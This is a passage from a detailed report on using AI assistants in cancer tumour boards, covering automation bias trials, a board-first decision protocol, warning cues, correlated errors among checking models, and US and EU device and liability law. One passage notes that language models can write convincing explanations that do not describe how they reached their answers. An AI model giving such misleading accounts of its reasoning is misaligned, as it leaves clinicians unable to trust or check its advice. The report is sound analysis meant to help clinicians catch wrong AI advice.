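An AI that has seen the board's plan can agree with it because it was influenced by the plan, even if told to ignore it. The hospital should run the tool on the case file before the board meets and store the answer. The file itself may also sway the AI, because referring doctors often state the treatment they have in mind ("suitable for chemotherapy?"). Somebody should remove such suggestions before running the tool.

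This flaw may also partly explain why the AI-first group did better. Physicians in the AI-second group received an opinion that their own answers had influenced, so it was less likely to contain something new. A board-first arrangement with a stored AI answer would avoid this problem, but the trial did not test one.

### Why the trial does not settle the order for tumour boards

The main problem is that the researchers did not plant any errors in the AI's advice. The AI alone scored 87% and the physicians 75%, so anything that made physicians follow the AI more closely was likely to raise their scores, even though following it does harm when it is wrong.

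In an invented example, a physician and the AI disagree in 20 cases, and one of them is right each time. If the physician sees the AI's answer first, they adopt it in 60% of these cases, whether it is right or wrong. If they form their own view first, they adopt it in 40%.

| Who is right in the 20 disagreements | Correct decisions, AI-first | Correct decisions, own view first |
|---|---|---|
| AI in 14, physician in 6 | 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 6 = 10.8 | 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 6 = 9.2 |
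| AI in 6, physician in 14 | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 14 = 9.2 | 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 14 = 10.8 |

The better order depends on whether the board or the AI is more likely to be right. Everett and colleagues tested a situation like the one in the first row. The second row applies when the file lacks a decisive fact that a board member knows, and the board usually cannot tell beforehand which cases those are. Qazi and colleagues did plant errors in their trial and found a large loss, but they did not compare the two orders.

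Like Microsoft's study, the trial tested diagnosis rather than treatment choice, and its physicians knew nothing about the patient beyond the written case.

The physicians also worked alone, so the trial could not measure how a board's discussion might affect their use of the AI's answer. Changing an answer is easy in private. In the AI-second group, 14 physicians asked the system no further questions, and all 14 still changed something after reading its analysis. A surgeon who has just argued for an operation in front of ten colleagues may find it harder to change position, and the Mainz researchers mention this as a possible drawback of their own order. But a board can also correct a member whom the AI has misled.

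For treatment proposals, it is more cautious to have the board decide before it sees the AI's answer, at least until a study compares the two orders in whole boards with errors planted in the AI's advice. The board probably loses some of the benefit of good advice this way, but bad advice does less damage, and there is a record of what the board changed after seeing the AI's answer.

### A board-first protocol for one patient

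In an invented example, surgeons removed a stage II colon cancer from a 74-year-old man four weeks ago, and the board has to decide whether he needs chemotherapy. The options are the three in the study by Birsin and colleagues.

| Step | What happens | What someone writes down |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fill the gaps | The presenter receives the AI's summary and its list of missing items, but no treatment proposal | "Mismatch repair result not in file. Laboratory confirms: normal." |
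| 2. Store the AI's proposal | The coordinator adds the result, removes the referring doctor's suggested treatment and runs the tool | The AI's full answer, the model version and the date |
| 3. Collect private views | After the presentation, each member notes a treatment and the main reason | Four for observation, one for a fluoropyrimidine |
| 4. Decide provisionally | The board discusses the case as usual | "Observation. Stage II, no high-risk features." |
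| 5. Show the AI's proposal | The coordinator puts the stored answer on the screen | "AI: chemotherapy with oxaliplatin, because only nine lymph nodes were examined." |
| 6. Check the difference | The pathologist opens the original report, and the chair asks what the AI did not know | "Nine nodes confirmed. Patient has numb feet from diabetes, not in file." |
| 7. Decide finally | The board keeps or changes its plan and gives the reason | "Changed. We had overlooked the node count. Offer a fluoropyrimidine or observation, no oxaliplatin. Pathologist to look for more nodes first." |

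Mismatch repair corrects errors in DNA. If it had been faulty in this tumour, a fluoropyrimidine alone would probably have done little good, so the board needed the test result before choosing a treatment. Because the first step showed that the result was missing, the laboratory could supply it before the meeting.

Writing the private notes in the third step takes less than a minute and protects members from anchoring on each other's opinions as well as on the AI's answer. If the most senior surgeon speaks first and favours observation, a member who wrote "fluoropyrimidine" has a reason to speak up, and the chair can ask what members wrote.

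The AI was right about the lymph nodes. Guidelines generally treat fewer than 12 examined nodes as a risk factor, because the cancer may have reached an unexamined node. The board had written "no high-risk features", so it had clearly missed this, and a change on this basis would have met the Mainz ethics committee's condition. The AI's preference for oxaliplatin would not have met it. That drug can cause lasting nerve damage, and the patient's feet were already numb, information the AI did not have. The board therefore accepted the AI's finding about the nodes but rejected the proposed treatment.

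A hospital that adopts the Mainz condition should let the board reopen a decision because of an error of judgement as well as a missing fact. The committee allowed changes when the board had "misjudged" something, and a board that reopens decisions only for missing facts will reject some good advice. If the AI gives a different recommendation based on the same facts and cites a trial that supports it, the board should read the trial before keeping its own plan.

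Going through all seven steps for 30 patients would take too long. Instead, the coordinator can store the AI's proposals for all of them and compare these with the board's provisional decisions during the meeting. The board then looks only at disagreements that could matter to the patient and at a few randomly chosen agreements. The agreements give the board a chance to find mistakes that it and the AI both made, and keep it from seeing only proposals for more treatment.

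With the record, a specialist from another hospital can also read the provisional and final decisions for each changed case, without knowing which came first, and judge which was better for the patient. Nobody reported doing this in Bangalore.

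## Helping clinicians catch wrong advice

A board that decides on a plan before it sees the AI's answer can compare the two, but someone still has to notice when the answer is wrong. Warning cues, explanations, training and changes to the discussion could all help clinicians notice. Researchers have tested most of these on people working alone, but apparently none on a whole tumour board. Each can also lead clinicians to reject good advice.

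### A traffic light for each recommendation

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, provides the best evidence for warning cues. In the study, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six vignettes and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a traffic-light signal with a numerical rating for each recommendation. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

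According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average sets the colour of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. If the usual accuracy is 90%, ratings of 100, 100 and 75 average just under 92, so the light is orange, as it would be if all three ratings were 92. Showing the three ratings separately would let clinicians see when one model is much less confident than the others.

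The 7.6-point gain is an average across all six vignettes, so it doesn't show whether the cues helped physicians reject wrong advice, accept right advice or both. If the whole gain came from the three vignettes with wrong advice, the gain in those was about 15 points. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure, because the same group saw both.

GPT-5.1 was both the adviser and one of the three checkers. This probably did little harm in the trial, because the researchers had inserted the errors and GPT-5.1 had a fair chance of spotting mistakes it had not made. In routine use the mistakes will be its own, and it may well fail to catch them when it checks, so the light could work less well in a hospital than it did in the trial.

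### When the checking models share the error

Using checkers from other companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

both accept it = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both accept 1%. With a correlation of 0.3, close to what the researchers measured, both accept 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7%. So when the adviser makes a mistake, the checker misses it 37% of the time instead of 10%.

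Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true-or-false claims. With one method of reading the models' judgements, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the two from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. A hospital should therefore choose checkers mainly for their accuracy.

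Models also make the same mistakes as one another on medical questions. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested five recent models on 100 questions in English and Turkish. The models answered 97.7% correctly. Five questions drew two or more wrong answers, and for each of these questions, all the wrong answers were the same. Some of these repeats may come from one model failing in both languages. The errors clustered in multistep probability calculations and in facts that change over time. Outdated facts are a particular concern for tumour boards, because all the checkers may miss a guideline change from last month.

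Disagreement between models is still a useful sign that an answer may be wrong. On 169 radiology questions in *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, a median of 88% of the models gave the majority answer when it was right, but only 56% did when it was wrong. Agreement is a less useful sign that an answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered hard science questions 50 times each. Even when at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but better models won't necessarily solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

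The confidence ratings behind the light may be unreliable too. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found that models' confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.124 at most), and Grok rated its confidence ten out of ten for 69% of its answers.

Wrongly signalling that AI advice is safe to follow could be worse than giving no signal. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked members of the public to predict people's incomes, reoffending and dating choices, first alone and then with AI advice. The table shows how often the 89 participants who saw three AI advisers kept a correct answer when most of the advisers were wrong.

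| Task | All three AIs wrong | Two wrong, one dissenting |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

The cases that misled all three AIs may also have been harder for people, so unanimity may not explain the whole gap. A green light presents the same kind of unanimity, so it is reasonable to infer that it would have some of the same effect on physicians.

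Whether the light helps depends on how often it turns green for wrong recommendations. In an invented example, clinicians give up 40% of their correct answers when wrong advice comes without a light, 20% when the light is red or orange, and 60% when it is green. If the light turns green for 10% of wrong recommendations, the over-reliance rate falls to 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 24%. If it does so for 37%, the rate falls only to 35%, and at 50% the light doesn't help. A hospital can estimate this share by running the light on every recommendation its local test found harmful.

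An easier way to warn clinicians is to instruct the assistant to check whether it has enough information before it answers. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested this on four models and found that the share of answers showing unsafe overconfidence fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. However, in 52 of 1,200 pairs of answers, the one given without the instruction was safe and the one given with it was unsafe. Another AI model scored the answers, and the size of the improvement depended on which model did the scoring. The study did not measure what clinicians did with the answers.

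### Showing the AI's reasons

A 2023 vignette study in *JAMA* by Jabbour and colleagues found little sign that showing clinicians why an AI recommends something helps them notice when the reason is bad. The 457 hospital clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. A deliberately biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points when an image also showed which parts of the X-ray the AI had relied on. The 2.2-point difference between the two declines could easily be due to chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the images clearly highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

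Language models can explain their answers in words, which might work better than highlighting part of an X-ray. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4. The last column covers cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong.

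| Format of GPT-4's answer | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best accuracy, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians spot the model's errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses less often with the reasoning than with the ranked list, but about as often as with the plain answer. Part of the gain in accuracy came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. GPT-4 also got different cases wrong in each format, so the percentages in the last column are only roughly comparable.

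Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a ranked list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering what is not on it. Assistants in tumour boards often propose several treatments, and a list of five that omits surveillance might stop the board from considering it.

Two studies of AI-assisted melanoma diagnosis reached different results on whether explanations raise accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found no gain over AI advice without explanations, while *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found a gain of 2.8 points among 76 dermatologists. Both results are averages across cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

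Clinicians may not use explanations when they most need them. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors treated a mannequin with sepsis while an AI display suggested drug doses. The 19 doctors with eye-tracking data glanced at unsafe suggestions 37% more often than at safe ones, but when a suggestion was unsafe they looked no more often at the explanation or the patient's chart. The 38 doctors still stopped 83% of the unsafe suggestions, or 92% including those for which they asked for a senior opinion. The unsafe doses were extreme, so the doctors hardly needed an explanation to recognise them, and a plausible but wrong cancer treatment would be harder to catch.

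### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

A cited source is also a kind of reason, and it seems to make the answer easy to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before and after seeing an assistant's answer with its sources. Physicians had to judge whether each cited passage supported the assistant's answer before giving their final one. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

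| | Judged at least one citation supportive | Judged none supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Gave up a right first answer after wrong advice | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The second row is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more favourably. Still, asking people to read the citations did not prevent over-reliance.

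A passage can fit the topic without proving the answer, as in the ibuprofen example. A guideline that recommends chemotherapy with radiotherapy for stage IIIA lung cancer seems to support the AI's standard plan for the invented woman in the earlier sections. But her lung may already have received radiation in 2013, and the guideline does not show that the plan is safe in that case. Clinicians should therefore ask whether the passage would still fit if the AI's answer were wrong for this patient, and look for other evidence if it would.

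### What training can do

Nobody knows how much AI training protects physicians from wrong advice. Everyone in the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken a course, so we can't tell from the 14-point loss how much the course helped. Untrained physicians might have lost more, or they might have lost the same 14 points. The warning-cue trial had no untrained group either, because it required everyone to have had at least ten hours of training. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give some in each group sound advice and others flawed advice.

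*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that physicians may benefit more from AI when trained to use it. This benefit could come from accepting more good advice, without getting any better at rejecting bad advice.

There is better evidence that expertise in the specialty itself helps. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation with 20 residents, those at a higher level of radiology training were much less prone to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). The sample was small, but the mammography trial by Dratsch and colleagues also found that experience reduced the harm from wrong AI advice, though it did not remove it. Since experience takes time to build, a hospital can instead have the right specialist check each part of the AI's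 answer.

Clinicians may not learn to spot a tool's errors just by using it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Physicians gave these patients the treatment more often and judged it more effective for them, although the recoveries they saw contradicted the classification. The same happened when the treatment did not work for anyone. Learning from results should be even harder in oncology, where a recurrence may take years to appear. It therefore seems sensible to train board members on past cases from their own hospital, with some errors planted in the AI's advice, and to tell them the right answer straight after each case, although no trial has shown that this works.

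### Whether several specialists catch more errors

In theory, discussion should help a lot in catching wrong advice. Suppose each of five specialists has a 40% chance of noticing an error, independently of the others, and always speaks up after noticing one. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%. If those who notice the error speak up only 80% of the time, the chance is still 85%.

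But if only the radiation oncologist could recognise the error, as in the 71.8 Gy case, the chance falls to 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%, however many other members attend. It would help more if the chair asked the radiation oncologist directly whether earlier treatment limits the dose, and asked the surgeon and the pathologist similar questions about their own fields.

There is little evidence on groups advised by AI, and it is mixed. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, co-written by Li at Purdue University, compared how groups and individuals used AI advice to judge the risk that defendants would reoffend. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, but were more confident when they overturned a wrong recommendation. A tumour board might do better because its main advantage is combining the knowledge of different specialists, which the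 groups in this study could not do.

Differences in rank could weaken that advantage. The Brazilian survey found that some members already hesitate to speak up, and contradicting a senior surgeon will probably be even harder when the AI's advice matches the surgeon's view. Colleagues who do object don't always change the decision. In Festor and colleagues' simulation, a nurse made up to three scripted attempts to talk doctors out of their decisions about unsafe AI advice and succeeded only 5% of the time, though a department head might have had more success.

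Time pressure probably makes wrong advice harder to catch. The pathologists in the study by Rosbach and colleagues gave the AI's estimate somewhat more weight under a countdown, and a board with three minutes per patient has little time to hear a doubtful member out. No study seems to have measured how rank or time pressure affects a tumour board's response to wrong AI advice, so applying these results to a board is an inference. The results are another reason for the private notes in the board-first protocol and for inviting junior members to speak first.

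### Assigning someone to argue against the AI

A board can also ask one member to argue against the AI's proposal. This gives a hesitant member permission to object, and ensures that someone looks for problems even when everyone agrees. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested a language model in this role in groups with junior members. One junior felt less isolated and said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another doubted the effort was worthwhile if the decision stayed the same. The researchers also warn that too much criticism can overload a group and worsen its mood. An AI dissenter may share the assistant's mistakes, so a specialist seems a better choice.

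Dissent can also keep people from accepting correct AI advice. In the experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba, participants who started with a wrong answer switched to the AIs' correct one in 54% to 90% of cases, depending on the task, when all three AIs agreed. When one AI dissented, they switched in only 31% to 46% of cases. A board that argues against every proposal could therefore reject as much good advice as bad.

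The dissenter's role is best kept for proposals that could cause lasting harm, including some where the board and the AI agree. The chair should choose the dissenter before the meeting, rotate the job and avoid giving it to the most junior person. The dissenter needs only a minute to name the fact that would make the proposal wrong for this patient and say whether anyone has checked it. For the woman with lung cancer, that fact is the radiotherapy in 2013. A dissenter who finds no such fact should say so rather than invent an objection, because colleagues will soon stop listening to someone who objects every week as a formality.

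### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Evidence | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light with accuracy figure | One trial with 72 physicians: 7.6 points better reasoning | Three extra model ratings per recommendation | The checkers share the error and the light turns green |
| Instruction to check for missing information | Halved unsafe overconfidence in one test of models; effect on clinicians unknown | Very low | The assistant misjudges what it needs to know |
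| Step-by-step explanation | Better accuracy among 101 radiologists, but no fewer wrong diagnoses followed than with a plain answer | Reading time | Good prose makes a wrong plan convincing |
| Links to sources | Higher accuracy among 46 physicians, but more over-reliance when a source seemed to support a wrong answer | A few minutes per important claim | The source fits the topic but doesn't prove the answer |
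| AI training | No trial has compared trained with untrained physicians on wrong advice | 10 to 20 hours per person in the trials | Staff feel protected when they are not, or reject good advice |
| Board discussion with questions to each specialist | No test with wrong AI advice; lay groups relied on AI more than individuals | Meeting time | The one person who knows stays silent or is absent |
| Assigned dissenter | Indirect evidence from people outside medicine | About a minute for each selected case | Objections become routine, or good advice is lost |

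## Assigning responsibility for the decision

A board that checks its assistant carefully will still sometimes follow wrong advice or reject correct advice, and a patient may be harmed. Medical device law determines whether anyone outside the manufacturer had to examine the software before it was sold. Negligence and product liability law determine who may have to pay compensation.

### When US law treats the assistant as a medical device

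The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, makes a minor correction to the 6 January revision, which replaced the 2022 guidance.

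One product can contain both exempt and regulated functions, and a function must meet all four criteria to be exempt. The table applies these criteria to a tumour board.

| To be exempt, the software must | Probably meets the criterion | Probably fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors | Reads the radiologist's and pathologist's written reports | Measures the tumour on the CT scan itself |
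| 2. work with medical information about the patient, or with sources such as guidelines and trials | Uses clinic letters, laboratory results and a current guideline | Relies on text that nobody can trace or verify |
| 3. support a health professional's decision without directing it | Ranks several treatments for the board to consider | Issues one plan when others are reasonable, or advises the patient directly |
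| 4. let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation | Shows the dated guideline passage, the patient's matching details and any missing data | Ranks drugs without giving access to the studies behind the ranking |

The first criterion matters most to molecular tumour boards. If a clinician enters the result of an FDA-authorised EGFR test and the software lists the approved lung cancer drugs for that result, the function can be exempt. If the software instead reads the genetic variant file from the sequencing machine and recommends approved drugs, it is a device, even if the drugs are the same.

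A tool that reads a laboratory's written report on nine mutations, such as the Augsburg patient's, falls between these two examples. The FDA generally accepts a test result as medical information when clinicians use the test as labelled. But in another example, the FDA treats software as a device because the software uses genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation. The FDA's examples of exempt cancer software also mostly involve approved drugs, while molecular boards often discuss drugs outside their approved uses.

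The main change in 2026 concerns the third criterion. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that the 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a single answer instead of a list. The FDA still thinks such software fails the criterion, but it does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger, who are lawyers, note that this lets the agency change its mind later.

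Observation and a fluoropyrimidine were both reasonable for the invented 74-year-old with stage II colon cancer, so a tool that displayed only "chemotherapy with oxaliplatin" would not qualify for this leniency. A supplier can't know in advance which patients have only one appropriate option, so showing the alternatives is legally safer, and it also helps the board.

### Independent review and automation bias

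The fourth criterion, the most important for over-reliance, is that clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that suppliers state who should use the product and for which patients, what information it needs, how it works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in validation studies. The output should also show which of the individual patient's data are missing or unexpected.

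In 2026 the FDA moved its discussion of automation bias from the third criterion to this one, the fourth. It now considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is when it judges whether a clinician can really review the advice. Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for that review.

A tumour board's decisions are rarely urgent in this sense, so an assistant can meet the criterion. But the criterion concerns what the supplier intends the software to make possible. The FDA's examples depend on the user having enough time and training to assess the underlying studies. A board with three minutes per patient doesn't have that time in the meeting, so the hospital has to provide it beforehand. Even then, people who can check the advice often miss its errors, as the experiments on over-reliance showed.

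Language models pose another problem because they can write convincing explanations that do not describe how they reached their answers. The FDA suggests showing how the patient's details match the criteria in a guideline, which a clinician can check without relying on the model's explanation. The agency lists "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a supplier might describe, but none of its examples involves a language model, and the guidance is not binding. Any claim that a particular tumour board assistant is exempt is therefore a legal opinion unless the FDA has confirmed it.

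The FDA has not reviewed an exempt product, so exempt status is also no evidence of accuracy. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the lighter disclosure requirements but ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety. A hospital should get a written explanation from the supplier of which functions the supplier considers exempt and why. It should also do its own testing of the product, whether or not its functions are exempt.

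### Which European rules apply, and when

European law has no equivalent exemption for software whose advice clinicians can review. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to inform treatment decisions. Such software is normally in class IIa or higher, so a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices, must examine it before sale. It can be in class III, the highest, if a decision based on it could cause death or irreversible harm. That is plausible for many cancer treatments, so a hospital should ask for the class as well as the certificate. Software that only stores or searches records is generally not a device. Software that uses an LLM to summarise records does more than that, and whether it is a device depends largely on the purpose its manufacturer states.

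The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that a notified body must assess. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that this covers the vast majority of AI-enabled devices.

Article 14 of the Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations for a human decision. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. The trial by Qazi and colleagues suggested that awareness alone may not achieve much.

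Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the hospital has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Assigning it to "the board" is too vague. A named clinician should be able to stop the tool's use, and the chair should be able to set its advice aside without asking the supplier or the IT department.

These duties do not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. It was adopted on 8 July and has been in force since 27 July.

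| High-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | **2 August 2028** |

The date for an assistant that counts as a medical device is therefore 2 August 2028. Until then, the MDR applies in full. The AI Act's AI literacy provision also already applies, although the Omnibus softened it. Hospitals must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

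The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI that only assists users or makes a service more efficient. This change affects only AI that is part of another product. An assistant that is itself a device and needs assessment by a notified body remains high-risk, even if its supplier cites the narrower definition to argue otherwise.

The rules may change again before 2028. During the negotiations, Parliament proposed applying the AI Act to medical devices mainly through device law. The final text took this approach for machinery but not for medical devices, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *Digital Omnibus AI*. The Commission had already made a similar proposal in December 2025, as part of a reform of the MDR.

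Parliament's health committee voted on that reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but patients may still need them. A committee vote does not change the law, so hospitals should plan for August 2028 and follow the negotiations.

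A hospital can also take on a manufacturer's duties under Article 25 of the AI Act if it turns a general-purpose chatbot into a high-risk system by giving it a new purpose, such as recommending cancer treatment. The MDR exempts devices that a hospital makes and uses itself, but only under certain conditions, so a hospital that builds its own assistant should get legal advice before using it on patients.

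### Who may be liable

No court seems to have published a judgment on a tumour board that followed or rejected a language model's advice. Courts will probably start from the ordinary rules of negligence, under which clinicians are liable if they failed to do what reasonably competent colleagues would have done and that failure harmed the patient. The conclusions in the table are inferred from those rules rather than taken from decided cases, and the details vary between countries and between US states.

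| What the board did | Plan within accepted practice | Plan outside accepted practice |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | A claim against the clinicians is hard to win; one against the supplier depends on whether the software was defective | The clinicians are exposed, and the hospital or supplier may share liability |
| Rejected right advice | The clinicians are probably protected, unless using such advice has itself become accepted practice | The clinicians are exposed, and the stored advice shows that they had a warning |

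A competent radiation oncologist would ask whether the woman with stage IIIA lung cancer had received radiotherapy before. If the board adopted the AI's standard plan without asking and the treatment injured her lung, "the software recommended it" would be a poor defence. The supplier could say that its tool never received the 2013 treatment record, and the hospital might then have to explain why the record was missing.

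These rules favour the conventional plan. A board that follows accepted practice is fairly safe from liability in both rows, even when the AI's unusual advice would have been better for the patient. Fear of liability can therefore lead a board to under-rely on the AI, so its reasons for rejecting advice deserve as much scrutiny as its reasons for accepting it.

Board members who have never met the patient may also owe a duty of care. In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), the Minnesota Supreme Court allowed a claim against a hospital doctor who had advised a nurse practitioner by telephone about a patient he had never seen, because it was foreseeable that she would rely on his advice. The case involved neither a tumour board nor AI, and some other states require a doctor–patient relationship, but specialists who assume that only the treating doctor is legally responsible for the plan may be wrong.

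Hospitals are commonly liable for their employees' negligence. Many US courts also recognise a hospital's own duty to run safe systems. A hospital that introduced an assistant without testing it, or ignored complaints about it, could be liable even if each clinician behaved reasonably.

The EU will soon have clearer liability rules for suppliers than the US, where courts disagree on whether software counts as a product. The new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and AI, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, once member states have put it into national law. An injured patient must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the supplier was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers defective products, so it does not make a clinician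 strictly liable for a poor decision. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

Before signing a contract, the hospital should check who pays if the software causes harm and whether the supplier must keep old model versions and logs. Without those records, it may be impossible to reconstruct the software's advice if a claim arrives three years later.

### What ESMO's guidance covers

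Courts may use professional guidance as evidence of good practice, although it isn't law. *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025), or ELCAP, comes from the European Society for Medical Oncology, the professional body for cancer doctors. Wong, Verlingue and colleagues developed it with 20 experts between November 2024 and February 2025, using a literature review and a Delphi process, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds until they reach consensus.

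ELCAP divides language models into three types, which ESMO Daily Reporter's *Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology* describes:

- Patient-facing models, such as chatbots that answer questions about symptoms, should supplement clinical care under supervision and protect patients' data.
- Clinician-facing models, which support decisions or draft documents, need formal validation and openness about their limits, and a clinician stays responsible.
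- Background systems, which extract data from records or match patients to trials, need testing before use, continuous monitoring and oversight by the institution.

A tumour board assistant can be both clinician-facing and background software. It presents treatment proposals to clinicians and compiles the timeline in the background. The background function needs particular attention because board members may not know that a model selected the information they see.

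ESMO (2025) covers models that assist clinicians under supervision and leaves autonomous agents, which can start actions without a direct request, to future guidance. A product's name does not show which category it belongs to. HemaGuide is called an "agent" and chooses its own method, but it produces a recommendation for clinicians to review. By contrast, an agent that detects a missing scan, orders it and moves the patient to next week's meeting affects the patient's care before anyone reviews its work.

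ELCAP leaves open which actions an agent may take alone, who must approve the others and who is responsible for an error in a long chain of steps. Until there is guidance, a tumour board's agent should be able to prepare orders and referrals but not send them, and a named person should approve each one.

### What to tell the patient

Consent law mainly concerns the treatment rather than the tools that helped choose it. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about a treatment's material risks and about reasonable alternatives. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the court left doctors to judge which alternatives are reasonable, provided that a responsible body of medical opinion supports their judgement. So if an AI suggests a treatment that the board considers reasonable, doctors should tell the patient about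 it, but they need not offer it if the board has good grounds to consider it unreasonable.

Whether the use of AI must be disclosed to patients depends on the jurisdiction. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners to tell patients if they use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations based on the patient's record. The EU AI Act requires that people be informed about high-risk systems that assist decisions about them, but this duty covers only the uses in Annex III, not an assistant that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. European data protection law still entitles patients to information about how the hospital uses their data.

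Oncologists favoured going further than most of these rules. Researchers at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute surveyed 204 US oncologists in 2022 and 2023, as Dana-Farber Cancer Institute's *Study provides a first look at oncologists' views on ethical implications* describes. HealthDay's *Ethical Issues Abound in Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (2024) gives the main results:

| View | Share of oncologists |
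|---|---|
| Oncologists should be able to explain the AI model | 84.8% |
| Patients should be able to explain it | 23.0% |
| Patients should consent to its use in treatment decisions | 81.4% |
| If AI and oncologist disagree, present both options and let the patient decide | 36.8% |
| AI developers are responsible for legal problems arising from its use | 90.7% |
| Physicians share that responsibility | 47.1% |

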